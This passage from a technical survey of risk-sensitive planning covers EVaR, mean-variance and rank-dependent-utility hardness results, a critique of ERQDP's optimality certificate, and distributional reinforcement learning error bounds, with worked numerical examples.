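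This bound assumes that the planner finds the best of all such functions. The search has about 400 dimensions, and the objective is not concave in them. Bäuerle and Glauner suggest a global method such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local peak. A run of limited length may still miss the optimum. Moghimi and Ku instead compute the matching g directly from the quantiles of the current policy. This takes much less computation than a global search but may stop at a local optimum.

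Bäuerle and Glauner apply the theory to an insurer that buys a new reinsurance contract each year and wants to minimise its cost of capital, calculated with a spectral measure. If the reinsurer charges the expected claims plus a fixed percentage, the best contracts are stop-loss contracts, in which the insurer bears losses up to a limit and the reinsurer pays the rest.

### EVaR as a search over entropic problems

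EVaR is already defined as a maximum, so the reduction takes one line:

max over π of EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { max over π of ERM_β(X) + (log α)/β }.

For each β, the Bellman equation for exponential utility solves the inner problem, with a risk parameter that shrinks over time if there is discounting. *RASR* (2022) applies the reduction to problems where the transition probabilities are also uncertain. It calls its recursion the first exact dynamic program for the entropic measure with discounting, although Chung and Sobel's method is much older. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) uses the same reduction and shows that an optimal policy can be approximated in time polynomial in the approximation error.

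A short argument shows why a modest grid of β values is enough. Raising β lowers the entropic value but makes the negative term (log α)/β smaller. Between neighbouring grid points β₁ < β₂, the objective can therefore exceed its value at β₁ by at most log(1/α) · (1/β₁ − 1/β₂), which suggests spacing the grid evenly in 1/β. For very small β, the entropic value is within βR²/8 of the mean, so the grid can start at β = 8ε/R². An error of at most ε then takes about

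R² · log(1/α) / (8ε²)

entropic problems. With R = 100, α = 0.2 and ε = 1, that is about 2,000, however many states there are. The result is approximate, with a bound that the planner can choose in advance.

A planner cannot safely replace the grid with a search that only moves uphill, because the objective can have more than one peak. In the tree with node D at α = 0.85, the objective peaks at 54.7 near β = 0.012, where B is best. It falls to 53.0 at β ≈ 0.0167, where the two plans tie, and rises to a second peak of 53.4 near β = 0.021, where A is best. An uphill search starting from a large β would stop at this lower peak and return A instead of B.

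Over an infinite horizon with discounting, the parameter shrinks towards zero, so the planner can use the entropic recursion for T steps and maximise the mean from then on, with a loss of at most βγ²ᵀR²/8. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and R = 10, this bound is 0.18 after 20 steps and 0.0003 after 50. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove a bound for a similar scheme that also covers other smooth utilities and other forms of discounting.

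### How close EVaR is to CVaR

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, recommend EVaR because it keeps most of the computational advantages of the entropic measure and closely approximates CVaR and VaR at the same level. The approximation can be poor enough to change the decision. In the tree with node D at α = 0.4, the values are:

| Plan | CVaR at 0.4 | EVaR at 0.4 |
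|---|---|---|
| A at D | 40 | 40 |
| B at D | 50 | about 17 |

EVaR selects A and CVaR selects B. (No finite β attains the 40 for plan A. The expression only approaches it as β grows.)

EVaR is easier to optimise partly because its best policies depend on less of the history. In the variant where the person earns 0 or 60 before reaching D, an entropic planner without discounting makes the same choice at D in both cases. So no value of β produces the best plan for CVaR, which is to gamble after earning 0 and play safe after earning 60.

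### All entropic policies at once

The same entropic solutions work for every level α, since α appears only in the added term (log α)/β. If the horizon is finite, a finite list is enough to describe the best policy for every β.

Two policies tie at β when E[exp(−βX)] is the same for both. The difference between these two averages is a weighted sum of exponentials, one for each possible return. With n possible returns, this sum is zero for at most n − 1 values of β, unless it is zero everywhere, and β = 0 is always one of those values. The tree has three possible returns, so A and B can tie at no more than one positive β. They tie at about β = 0.0167, and B is better below that value and A above it.

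A finite problem has finitely many deterministic Markov policies, so the range of β splits into finitely many intervals with one optimal policy on each. A planner who has found every point where the optimal policy changes can then compute the best EVaR for any α exactly, apart from any error in the one-dimensional maximisation over β within each interval. There may still be many intervals, because the number of policies can be enormous.

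### Problems that end at a random time

A common justification for discounting is that it models a process that may stop. When the objective is the mean, the two are equivalent, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same value as a 0.9 chance of continuing after each step. Su and colleagues show that they are not equivalent under risk aversion, and that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose every step gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is always 10, so its entropic value is 10 for any β. If the process instead continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the total reward still has a mean of 10 but can be as low as 1. Its entropic value is 7.2 at β = 0.1 and 4.0 at β = 0.5.

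Su and colleagues therefore drop discounting and study total reward in transient MDPs, where the expected number of steps before the process stops is finite under every stationary policy. They prove that a stationary deterministic policy is optimal for both the entropic measure and EVaR. The risk parameter no longer shrinks and there is no deadline, so the best action does not depend on the time or the running total. Exponential versions of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming compute the entropic policies. The results allow a mixture of positive and negative rewards. Earlier work required all rewards to have the same sign, which made continuing either always better or always worse than stopping.

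The entropic value can be minus infinity even though the process is certain to stop. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the process continues with probability 0.9. Each additional step multiplies the probability of a run by 0.9 and its exponential penalty by exp(β), so the expected penalty is finite only for β below log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. The search for the best EVaR can skip any β that gives every policy a value of minus infinity.

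### Optimized certainty equivalents

An optimized certainty equivalent, introduced by Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle, has the form

max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }.

One can read b as an amount that the person spends now against an uncertain income X, with u measuring how she feels about what is left. Different utility functions give familiar objectives:

- u(x) = −max(−x, 0)/α gives CVaR at level α;
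- u(x) = (1 − exp(−βx))/β gives the entropic risk measure;
- u(x) = x − λx² gives the mean minus λ times the variance.

As with CVaR, the utility depends only on the difference X − b, so a single backward pass covers every b. Moghimi, Coache and Ku run this backward induction on the state, the time and the running total, then search a grid for the best starting offset. For a known finite horizon, they prove that the backward induction is optimal for every offset. The only approximation comes from the grids.

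Their method also allows discount functions other than γᵗ, such as hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward after t steps by 1 + kt. In their example, an agent on a small map commits to one of six targets, which differ in distance and risk. Each combination of three degrees of risk aversion and two discount functions leads to a different target. Switching from γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but makes both risk-averse agents choose farther ones. This is because hyperbolic discounting penalises early delays more and later delays less, which favours a nearby gamble for the risk-neutral agent and a safe, distant reward for the risk-averse agents.

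Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, extend the pattern further. In their framework for costs Y, the risk is

min over v of h( E[f(Y, v)], v ),

where f is convex in the auxiliary number v and h increases in its first argument. This covers all optimized certainty equivalents and EVaR, as well as the smallest mean absolute deviation from a point, E|Y − v|. Since h is increasing, minimising the inner expectation over policies is enough, and the running total again makes that problem solvable.

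Like the search over thresholds for CVaR, the search over v can have several local optima. Han and colleagues propose alternating between updating the policy and sampling better values of v, and they prove that this converges under certain conditions, though convergence alone does not rule out a local optimum. Because v is a single number, a planner who can solve the inner problem exactly can check a fine grid of values instead.

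### Mean and variance

The mean minus λ times the variance fits the pattern because the variance of X is the minimum of E[(X − b)²] over all targets b. The planner maximises E[X − λ(X − b)²] for each b and keeps the best result. Trying only targets spaced Δ apart lowers the objective by at most λΔ²/4.

The mean-variance objective is questionable because it can fall when a possible return rises. The plan with A returns 40 or 100 with equal probability, so its value at λ = 0.02 is 70 − 0.02 × 900 = 52. If the 100 rises to 200, the value falls to −8. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that a person who has been unexpectedly lucky may seek losses to keep the variance small.

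Mannor and Tsitsiklis study the constrained version, where the task is to decide whether any policy has a mean of at least m and a variance of at most v. They prove that this is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves it quickly on all inputs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof turns a list of whole numbers into a sequential decision problem. With probability one half, the process ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the person goes through the list and chooses to gain or lose each number. Her return has zero variance only if the gains and losses cancel, so finding a zero-variance policy means splitting the list into two groups with equal sums, which is a known NP-hard problem.

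The proof relies on large numbers, which allow a vast range of possible running totals. If rewards are small integers, the table of totals stays small enough for linear programming to determine whether a policy exists with a given mean and a variance of at most v. The running time is pseudopolynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the values of the rewards rather than in their number of digits.

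The problem becomes harder when the policy cannot depend on the running total of rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this by encoding a logical formula as a decision problem whose rewards are all +1 or −1. A chance event picks one clause, and the decision maker selects a variable that should make the clause true, which earns +1 or −1. She then moves to a state for that variable and must choose the opposite reward to bring the total back to zero. A policy that depends on the total can always do this. A Markov policy has to make the same choice in a variable's state whichever clause led there, so it can always return the total to zero only if its choices form a consistent assignment of true and false that satisfies the whole formula. For Markov policies the problem is therefore strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small.

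The constraint also means that a randomised policy can do better than every deterministic one, which never happens for the objectives that fit the pattern. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 for certain, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed ½. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint takes the first action and has a mean of 0. A policy that takes the second action with probability 0.29, and the first otherwise, also satisfies the constraint and has a mean of 0.29.

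Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no exact pseudopolynomial algorithm for the general constrained problem, even with integer rewards. The achievable pairs of mean and mean square form a convex polygon, which linear programming can search, but subtracting the square of the mean to get the variance produces a set that may not be convex. Their approximation algorithm divides the range of means into narrow strips and finds the lowest mean square in each. For a required mean m, it returns a variance that lies, up to an error ε, between the lowest variances achievable for required means of m − ν and m + ν. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/ν, and the size of the problem and its rewards, and rounding extends the method to non-integer rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the finite-horizon problem as lacking an efficient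 solution method.

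## How hard is planning under rank-dependent utility?

A mixture of a few CVaRs can be optimized with a short outer search, but rank-dependent utility (RDU) is harder in general. Gildas Jeantet and Olivier Spanjaard proved in 2008 that finding the plan with the highest RDU in a decision tree is NP-hard, as Gilbert and Spanjaard recall in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*. Problem size here is the number of nodes in the tree, and backward induction maximizes the mean in time proportional to that number.

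Listing every plan is infeasible even for trees of moderate size. Suppose ten decisions alternate with ten chance events, and every node has two branches. The tree then has 349,525 decision nodes and 2¹⁰²³ (about 10³⁰⁸) plans.

### A logic puzzle as a decision tree

A reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. To turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a tree:

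1. Start with a chance event that leads to one of n decision nodes, one per variable, with equal probability.
2. At each decision node, let the person choose "true" or "false" for that variable.
3. Follow each choice with a chance event whose outcomes are the clauses that the choice satisfies, plus an outcome worth nothing.

Every plan is now an assignment, and a plan can reach a clause only if the assignment satisfies it. We choose the utilities and φ so that RDU counts the clauses a plan can reach, however often it reaches them. Let clause 1 have utility 1, clause 2 have utility 11, clause 3 have utility 111, and so on, and let each choice that satisfies clause i lead to it with probability 10⁻ⁱ. If a plan can reach clause i, the chance of getting at least that clause's utility is between 10⁻ⁱ/n and 10⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾/n. Let φ equal 10⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ on this range. The step from clause i−1 to clause i raises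 utility by 10ⁱ⁻¹, so it adds exactly 1 to RDU if the plan can reach clause i, and at most 0.1 if it cannot. Some plan therefore has an RDU of m if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

### Ordinary weighting functions are hard too

The φ in this construction is a step function built from the formula, with one step per clause, and no real person has such an attitude to risk. But the problem is also NP-hard for φ(p) = p² with linear utility. The proof is a reduction from max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

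Each point gets a decision node with the options "left" and "right", and chance picks one of these nodes with equal probability. For φ(p) = p², RDU is the lowest outcome plus the sum, over the steps between neighbouring outcomes, of each step's size times the squared probability of getting past it. Two steps are reserved for each link. At the first step, choosing left at one end of the link raises the probability of getting past the step by δ and choosing right lowers it by δ, while the effects are reversed at the other end. If the choices at the two ends match, the changes cancel and the probability stays at some value b. If they differ, the probability becomes b + 2δ or b − 2δ, and its square differs from b² by 4δ² plus or minus 4bδ.

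At the second step, every change has the opposite sign. With suitable step sizes, the terms in 4bδ cancel between the two steps, and each link between different groups adds the same positive amount to RDU. The best plan is therefore a maximum cut.

A similar construction, with one sign reversed, covers the optimistic function φ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². For small δ, the argument also applies to any smooth φ that is strictly convex over some range.

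Planning is easier when φ is convex and piecewise linear with few pieces, because RDU with linear utility is then a mixture of a few CVaRs. For any fixed number of pieces, the search over CVaR thresholds takes polynomial time. In a tree with only two possible returns, planning is easy for every φ, because maximising RDU then means maximising the probability of the better return.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so a planner can't use it to predict how long a particular tree will take to solve. It also doesn't rule out good approximations.

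### Concave, convex and inverse-S weighting

For possible returns x₀ < x₁ < … < x_N, let Q_k be the chance of getting at least x_k. The formula for RDU can then be rearranged as

RDU = u(x₀) + Σ [ u(x_k) − u(x_{k−1}) ] · φ(Q_k).

The differences in utility are positive and each Q_k is a sum of probabilities, so RDU is a concave function of the return distribution if φ is concave, and a convex function if φ is convex.

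When φ is concave, a coin toss between two plans is worth at least the average of their values, and it can be worth more than either. Take φ(p) = √p and linear utility. A sure 40 is worth 40, and a 0.16 chance of 100 is also worth 40, since √0.16 = 0.4. A fair coin between them gives 100 with probability 0.08 and at least 40 with probability 0.58, so it is worth

40 × √0.58 + 60 × √0.08 ≈ 47.4.

The person overweights small chances of a large gain. Tossing the coin preserves much of the value she places on such a chance, and more than half the time she still gets at least 40. The best mixture, worth 47.8, is to take the gamble with probability 0.36.

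When φ is convex, tossing a coin to choose between two plans is worth at most the average of their values, so some deterministic plan is always optimal. But a search that changes one decision at a time can stop at a suboptimal plan. Suppose a person with φ(p) = p² reaches one of two decision nodes with equal probability, and each offers the options from node D: A pays 40 for certain, and B pays 100 with probability 0.6. Choosing B at both nodes is worth 36. Switching only one of them to A lowers the value to 31, so the search stops with B at both nodes, even though A at both is worth 40.

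Measured weighting functions often have an inverse-S shape, first concave and then convex. In *Parametric Weighting Functions*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2008) derive such functions from conditions on preferences, along with power functions such as p² and √p. Inverse-S functions combine both difficulties, since the best plan may have to randomise and an algorithm searching for it may stop at a local optimum.

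*Décision séquentielle dans l'incertain* (Jeantet, 2008) gives an example with a crude function φ of this type, which jumps to 0.45 as soon as p is above zero and to 1 when p exceeds 0.7. An even gamble between 1 and 10 is worth 5.05 and a sure 5 is worth 5, but taking the gamble with probability 0.4 and the sure 5 otherwise is worth 7.25. The mixture is worth more because it pays at least 5 with probability 0.8, which φ weights as 1, and its 0.2 chance of 10 gets the same weight, 0.45, as an even chance.

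| Weighting function | Can randomising help? | Best deterministic plan | Best randomised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, fixed number of kinks | no | polynomial | no better than deterministic |
| φ(p) = p² | no | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| φ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² | yes | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Smooth inverse-S | yes | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Linear and integer programs for risk seekers

The randomised problem with concave φ is easy because the probabilities of reaching the nodes of a tree satisfy linear equations. The starting node has probability 1. A decision node's probability equals the sum of its successors' probabilities, and a chance node splits its probability among its successors in fixed proportions. Any non-negative solution defines a randomised plan, in which the chance of choosing a successor at a decision node is the successor's probability divided by the node's.

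Each Q_k is a sum of probabilities at the ends of the tree, so the planner maximises a concave function under linear constraints. If φ is piecewise linear, it is the minimum of several lines. The planner can then replace each φ(Q_k) with a new variable that cannot exceed any of these lines at Q_k, which makes the task a linear program. A curved φ such as √p needs a piecewise-linear approximation. An approximation error of at most ε changes the RDU of a plan by at most ε times the range of utilities.

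Jeantet and Spanjaard (2011), in *Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems*, give a mixed-integer program for finding deterministic plans under risk-seeking RDU. This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can force the person to choose exactly one option at each decision node. If the person may randomise, the program becomes an ordinary linear program.

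The standard way to solve one is to drop that requirement, which gives an upper bound, and then restore it for a few decisions at a time. In the example with √p, the first upper bound is the randomised optimum of 47.8, and both deterministic options are worth 40.

The same formulation does not work for convex φ. A convex piecewise-linear function is the maximum of several linear functions, and requiring a variable to stay below at least one of them is not a linear constraint.

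### Branch and bound for any weighting function

For arbitrary φ, Jeantet and Spanjaard use branch and bound. The algorithm fixes decisions one at a time. After each decision, it computes an upper bound on the RDU of the plans that share the decisions fixed so far, and it discards those plans if the bound is no higher than the RDU of a plan it has already found.

The algorithm computes the bound from an imaginary lottery. For each amount x, it finds the highest chance of getting at least x under any completion of the plan. This is an expected-utility problem, so dynamic programming solves it. Together these chances define a lottery that is at least as likely as any available plan to reach each amount. RDU never ranks a lottery below one it dominates, whatever the shape of φ, so the imaginary lottery's RDU is a valid upper bound.

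In the tree with node D, the highest chance of getting 100 is 0.8, which requires choosing B, and the highest chance of getting at least 40 is 1, which requires choosing A. The imaginary lottery therefore pays 100 with probability 0.8 and 40 otherwise. With φ(p) = p², this lottery gives a bound of 40 + 60 × 0.64 = 78.4, while the two real plans are worth 55 and 64. No plan achieves the bound, because a plan cannot choose both A and B at D. Once the algorithm fixes the choice at D, the bound is exact.

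Jeantet reports results for the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* A contestant faces up to 15 questions, can stop at any point, and may use each of three forms of help once:

| Version of the game | Decision nodes | φ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14,400 | not specified | under 1 second |
| Dependent questions | 75 million | convex | 2,992 seconds |
| Dependent questions | 75 million | concave | 4,026 seconds |

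The second version accounts for whether the contestant knows an answer. Its tree needed a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, but the search found an exact solution in about an hour, even though the problem is NP-hard.

The quiz may be an unusually favourable case because it has only 16 possible prizes, including zero, so the imaginary lottery has few steps. In a problem where rewards accumulate over many periods, almost every path can end with a different return. The bound then takes more computation, and it may discard fewer plans because it combines the best features of a larger number of incompatible plans.

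An influence diagram describes a problem more compactly than a tree. Each decision and each uncertain quantity gets one node, and arrows show what depends on what and what the person knows when she decides. Jeantet and Spanjaard extend their branch and bound to work from an influence diagram. But the best choice under RDU can still depend on the whole history, and a small diagram can represent a huge number of histories.

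An MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps can unfold into a tree with about 10¹³ histories. If the state includes the running total of rewards, the linear program for concave φ can be written over these extended states instead of the histories.

### ERQDP and its certificate

Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, propose Exact Rank–Quantile Dynamic Programming (ERQDP), a method for finite-horizon MDPs that avoids unfolding the tree. It covers CVaR and RDU with linear utility, and it has three parts.

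The method works backward through time. It divides each return distribution into K equally likely slices, from best to worst, and stores only the average of each slice. To evaluate an action, it pools the slices of all possible next states, adds the reward, sorts the results and regroups them into K slices. It then scores the action by weighting its slices according to φ, and keeps the action with the highest score.

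A second recursion evaluates the resulting policy by computing its whole return distribution, with returns rounded to multiples of 1/c. Over H steps, the rounding changes a policy's RDU by at most H/(2c), which is 0.05 for 10 steps and c = 100.

The method refines a policy by changing one action at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the RDU evaluated from the start. It then doubles K and repeats the process. At each stage it reports the gap between the RDU of the best policy found so far and an upper bound. This bound is the score from the backward pass plus an allowance for rounding and for the approximation of φ.

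For fixed K and c, the backward pass runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. This does not contradict NP-hardness, because the backward pass does not solve the original problem. It discards actions that look worse from the state where the person takes them, and ordinary backward induction fails for the same reason.

In the tree with node D, take φ(p) = p² and five slices. Option A has 40 in every slice and scores 40. Option B has slices of 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0 and scores 36, so the backward pass discards it. The score at the start is then 55.6. Adding the allowance of 1 for the approximation of φ gives a supposed upper bound of 56.6 without rounding, but the plan with B is worth 64.

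The refinement step corrects the plan here, since switching from A to B raises the RDU from 55 to 64. But in other trees it gets stuck. Suppose the person receives 100 immediately with probability 0.2, and otherwise reaches one of two copies of node D with probability 0.4 each:

| Choices at the two nodes | RDU, φ(p) = p² |
|---|---|
| A and A | 42.4 |
| A and B | 39.8 |
| B and B | 46.2 |

The backward pass selects A at both nodes, and changing the choice at either node alone makes the plan worse. As K grows, the upper bound approaches 42.4. The method would report a gap of almost zero for a plan that is 3.8 below the optimum, unless it started from the better plan.

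Mirzanejad and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is formal only for the "surrogate model" and is a diagnostic for the original objective, but elsewhere they say the method has a theoretical guarantee of optimality. Their proof shows that the backward pass correctly summarises each action's slices, but then applies "standard" backward induction, which does not work for this objective.

### ERQDP's benchmark results

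The problem also appears in one of the benchmarks, a betting game in which a player starts with 5 and plays ten rounds, staking up to 5 in each. She gains her stake with probability 0.7, gains ten times her stake with probability 0.05, and loses her stake with probability 0.25. Her wealth cannot exceed 100, and the cost is 100 minus her final wealth.

For CVaR at level 0.2, ERQDP's policy never bets, so its cost is always 95, although the reported gap is only about 10⁻¹⁴. Mirzanejad and colleagues list this result beside a policy from earlier work by Marc Rigter and colleagues whose worst fifth of costs averages 91.8. Even staking 1 in every round does better than never betting, with an average of about 93.

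A single bet loses with probability 0.25, so the worst fifth of its outcomes are all losses. The backward pass therefore rules out betting in the last round, then in each earlier round. Adding a single bet to the policy that never bets also makes the worst fifth worse, so the refinement step changes nothing. Ten small bets together are attractive because wins partly offset losses. ERQDP also never bets with φ(p) = p³ and ends with 5, although staking 1 in every round has an RDU of about 9.

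In an inventory problem with ten periods and up to 21 possible orders in each, ERQDP's policy has an average cost of 373.3 in its worst 2% of cases, compared with 386.5 for the best earlier policy. The second recursion evaluates the policy's actual return distribution, so this improvement does not rely on the certificate. The reported gap is 85.5, and the largest run took 3,260 seconds.

On four small maps, Mirzanejad and colleagues compare ERQDP with results that Ávila Pires and colleagues reported for trained policies. At levels of 0.1 and above, ERQDP's median advantage in CVaR ranges from 5.0 to 9.7. At 0.05, ERQDP has a median disadvantage of 4.4, even though the median reported gap is only 0.02.

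The comparison is a weak test of how well ERQDP handles risk because the largest advantage is at level 1, where CVaR equals the mean and ordinary dynamic programming would be enough. The reported speedups, up to 928-fold, compare training time with solving time.

ERQDP is therefore useful for finding and evaluating candidate policies, but its gap does not show how far they are from the best one. The imaginary lottery in Jeantet and Spanjaard's algorithm would give a valid bound, though a looser one. In the tree with two copies of node D, that bound is 67.7 and the optimum is 46.2.

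### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

Randomising also makes planning easier under Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which compares lotteries in pairs instead of giving each one a value. A function ψ(x, y), with ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y), measures how strongly a person prefers outcome x to outcome y. The person compares two lotteries by averaging ψ(x, y) over independent draws of x from the first and y from the second.

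If ψ is 1 when x is higher and −1 when it is lower, she prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the higher outcome. Such preferences can form a cycle. Gilbert and Spanjaard illustrate this with three dice:

- Die A has one face with 1 and five with 4.
- Die B has five faces with 3 and one with 6.
- Die C has three faces with 2 and three with 5.

A beats B with probability 25/36, B beats C with probability 21/36, and C beats A with probability 21/36. Since every die loses to another, Gilbert and Spanjaard define the best plan as the one that minimizes the largest margin by which any other plan is preferred to it.

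If the person may randomise, there is always a plan that no other plan beats. In the dice example, she can choose A and B with probability 3/13 each and C with probability 7/13. Gilbert and Spanjaard use a linear program to find such plans in a decision tree. The plan that does best against a given plan maximises an expected utility, so linear inequalities from backward induction can describe it. The program combines these inequalities with equations for the probabilities of reaching each node, and its size is proportional to the size of the tree. On complete binary trees, it took 2.8 seconds at depth 10 and 74 seconds at depth 12.

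For deterministic plans, the problem is NP-hard. The proof uses the 3-SAT tree described above and adds one option per clause at the start. Each of these options beats exactly the plans that cannot reach its clause, so a plan in the tree is unbeaten only if its assignment satisfies the formula. This problem becomes easy once the person may randomise, unlike planning under RDU with p².

Weighted expected utility, a special case, can be optimised in polynomial time for both kinds of plan. It ranks lotteries by the ratio E[u(X)]/E[w(X)], where w is a second, positive function of the outcome. Gilbert and Spanjaard guess the best ratio, λ, and use backward induction to maximise E[u(X) − λw(X)], which is an expected utility. They then set λ to the resulting plan's ratio and repeat until the ratio stops rising. This procedure, Dinkelbach's method, took under one second on trees with 349,525 decision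 nodes. On a version of the quiz with about 80 million nodes, it took 73 seconds and two or three backward passes.

Weighted expected utility can also reproduce Allais's choices. Gilbert and Spanjaard believe it is the first model that does so without making planning NP-hard, but RDU with one kink can do the same. For example, if the objective is half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.5, a sure 3,000 is worth 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000 is worth 2,800. When both probabilities are divided by four, the first option is worth 375 and the second 400, so the preference reverses, as it does for many people.

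### Cumulative prospect theory

Planning under cumulative prospect theory is at least as hard as planning under RDU. If every possible return is above the reference point, there are no losses, and the objective is RDU with the weighting function for gains. Any tree that is hard for RDU is therefore also hard for prospect theory with a low enough reference point.

Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Optimal Control Optimization Problems Driven by Non-Convexity Measures*, gives a typical weighting function,

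w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

which becomes w(p) = p at δ = 1. For the values of δ below 1 that researchers usually estimate, it has an inverse-S shape. The best plan may therefore have to randomise, and the linear program for concave φ does not apply.

That program extends to prospect theory if the weighting function for gains is concave and the one for losses is convex. The first condition makes the value of gains a concave function of the return distribution. The second makes the loss term concave too, because that term has a minus sign. The curvature of the value function doesn't matter, because it changes only the size of the steps between outcomes.

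The branch and bound described above still finds an optimal deterministic plan on a decision tree, whatever the weighting functions. Prospect theory, like RDU, never prefers a dominated lottery to the one that dominates it, so the imaginary lottery still gives a valid upper bound. In an MDP, the planner can evaluate any fixed policy exactly by computing its return distribution, but finding the best policy is as hard as before.

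The dynamic programs that Wang surveys solve a nested objective, so their policy can differ from the best one for the total return. Repeating the update converges to the best nested value if the update is a contraction and if raising the value of every later state never lowers the value of the current one.

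## What does distributional reinforcement learning add?

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns to act from experience, usually by estimating the mean return of each action in each state. Distributional reinforcement learning, which spread after a 2017 paper by Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos, estimates the whole probability distribution of the return instead. An agent can use this distribution to calculate the CVaR of its current policy, or almost any other objective. Finding the policy with the best CVaR is harder, and many published agents use a method that does not find it.

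### Passing distributions backwards

For a fixed policy, the return distribution follows a recursion much like the Bellman equation for the mean. If G(s) is the return from state s, then

G(s) has the same distribution as R + γ · G(S′),

where R is the next reward and S′ the next state. The right-hand side defines the distributional Bellman operator. It multiplies the outcomes at each possible next state by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the results according to the transition probabilities.

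In the tree with node D, suppose the policy chooses B. The return at D is 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Mixing this evenly with the certain 100 on the other branch gives 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the CVaR at level 0.4 is 50.

This calculation is exact, but Marthe and colleagues note that the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Agents therefore compress the distribution after each step in one of two ways.

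A quantile approximation keeps N outcomes, each with probability 1/N, and places them at the quantiles 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on. With N = 4, the distribution at D becomes 0, 0, 100, 100, and the distribution at the start becomes 0, 100, 100, 100. At the start, the approximation raises the chance of getting nothing from 0.2 to 0.25 and lowers the CVaR at 0.4 from 50 to 37.5.

A categorical approximation fixes N evenly spaced outcomes and adjusts their probabilities. When a return lies between two of these points, the approximation splits its probability between them in proportions that preserve the mean. With points at 0, 50 and 100, a guaranteed return of 40 becomes 50 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The mean is still 40, but the CVaR at 0.4 falls from 40 to 25. Unlike the quantile method, this method also requires the range of returns in advance. Marthe and colleagues add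 that quantile-based agents seem to perform better even when the objective is the mean.

### Statistics that need no distribution

Some objectives can be evaluated without storing distributions. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Mark Rowland and colleagues (2019) call a finite set of statistics Bellman closed if the reward distribution and the statistics' values at the next states always determine their values at the current state. The mean alone is Bellman closed, and so is the pair used earlier to compute the variance, the mean and the mean square.

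Rowland and colleagues showed that, with discounting, a set of expected utilities can be closed only if it consists of moments (the means of powers of the return). Without discounting, each power can also be multiplied by a common exponential of the return before taking the mean.

A list of quantiles is not closed. The four quantiles at D are 0, 0, 100 and 100 whenever the chance of getting nothing there is at least 3/8 and less than 5/8. Across that range, the true CVaR at the start varies from 53 down to about 22. An agent that stores only quantiles can't tell these cases apart, so it can introduce an error at every step.

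### How the errors add up

Marthe and colleagues bound the total error for a fixed policy. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions. If returns span a range Δ, approximating a distribution with N quantiles shifts it by at most Δ/(2N). The distributional Bellman operator never increases the largest distance between two sets of distributions, so earlier errors do not grow as the calculation moves backwards. Over a horizon of H steps, the approximation errors add up to at most HΔ/(2N).

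The last step is to convert this distance into an error in the objective. An objective has Lipschitz constant L if it changes by at most L times the distance between two distributions. The error in the objective is then at most

L · H · Δ / (2N).

For CVaR, L is 1/α. For expected utility, L is the steepest slope of the utility function, and for exponential utility this slope can grow exponentially with the range of returns. In the four-quantile example, the bound is 2.5 × 2 × 100/8 = 62.5, while the actual error is 12.5.

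Marthe and colleagues tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps with no decisions, where each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The exact distribution is easy to compute because there are only 71 possible totals. With N = 1,000, the bound is 70 × 70/2,000 = 2.45, which they report was about twice the actual distance. The errors in CVaR at levels 0.1 and 0.25 grew with the square of the horizon, as the bound does when Δ is proportional to H, but they were much smaller than the bound.

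The guarantee can be too loose to be useful. For CVaR at level 0.1, the bound for this chain is 24.5, although the mean return is only 35. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take 24,500 quantiles. Marthe and colleagues constructed a process in which each approximation is as bad as possible, and the total error still stayed below the bound.

### Choosing the action with the best CVaR

An agent that has learned return distributions can easily be made to look risk-averse. At each state, it calculates the CVaR, or another distorted mean, of each action's future return and picks the action with the highest value. Will Dabney and colleagues explored this rule in 2018, and Moghimi and Ku list several later agents that use it, including DSAC, ORAAC and CODAC.

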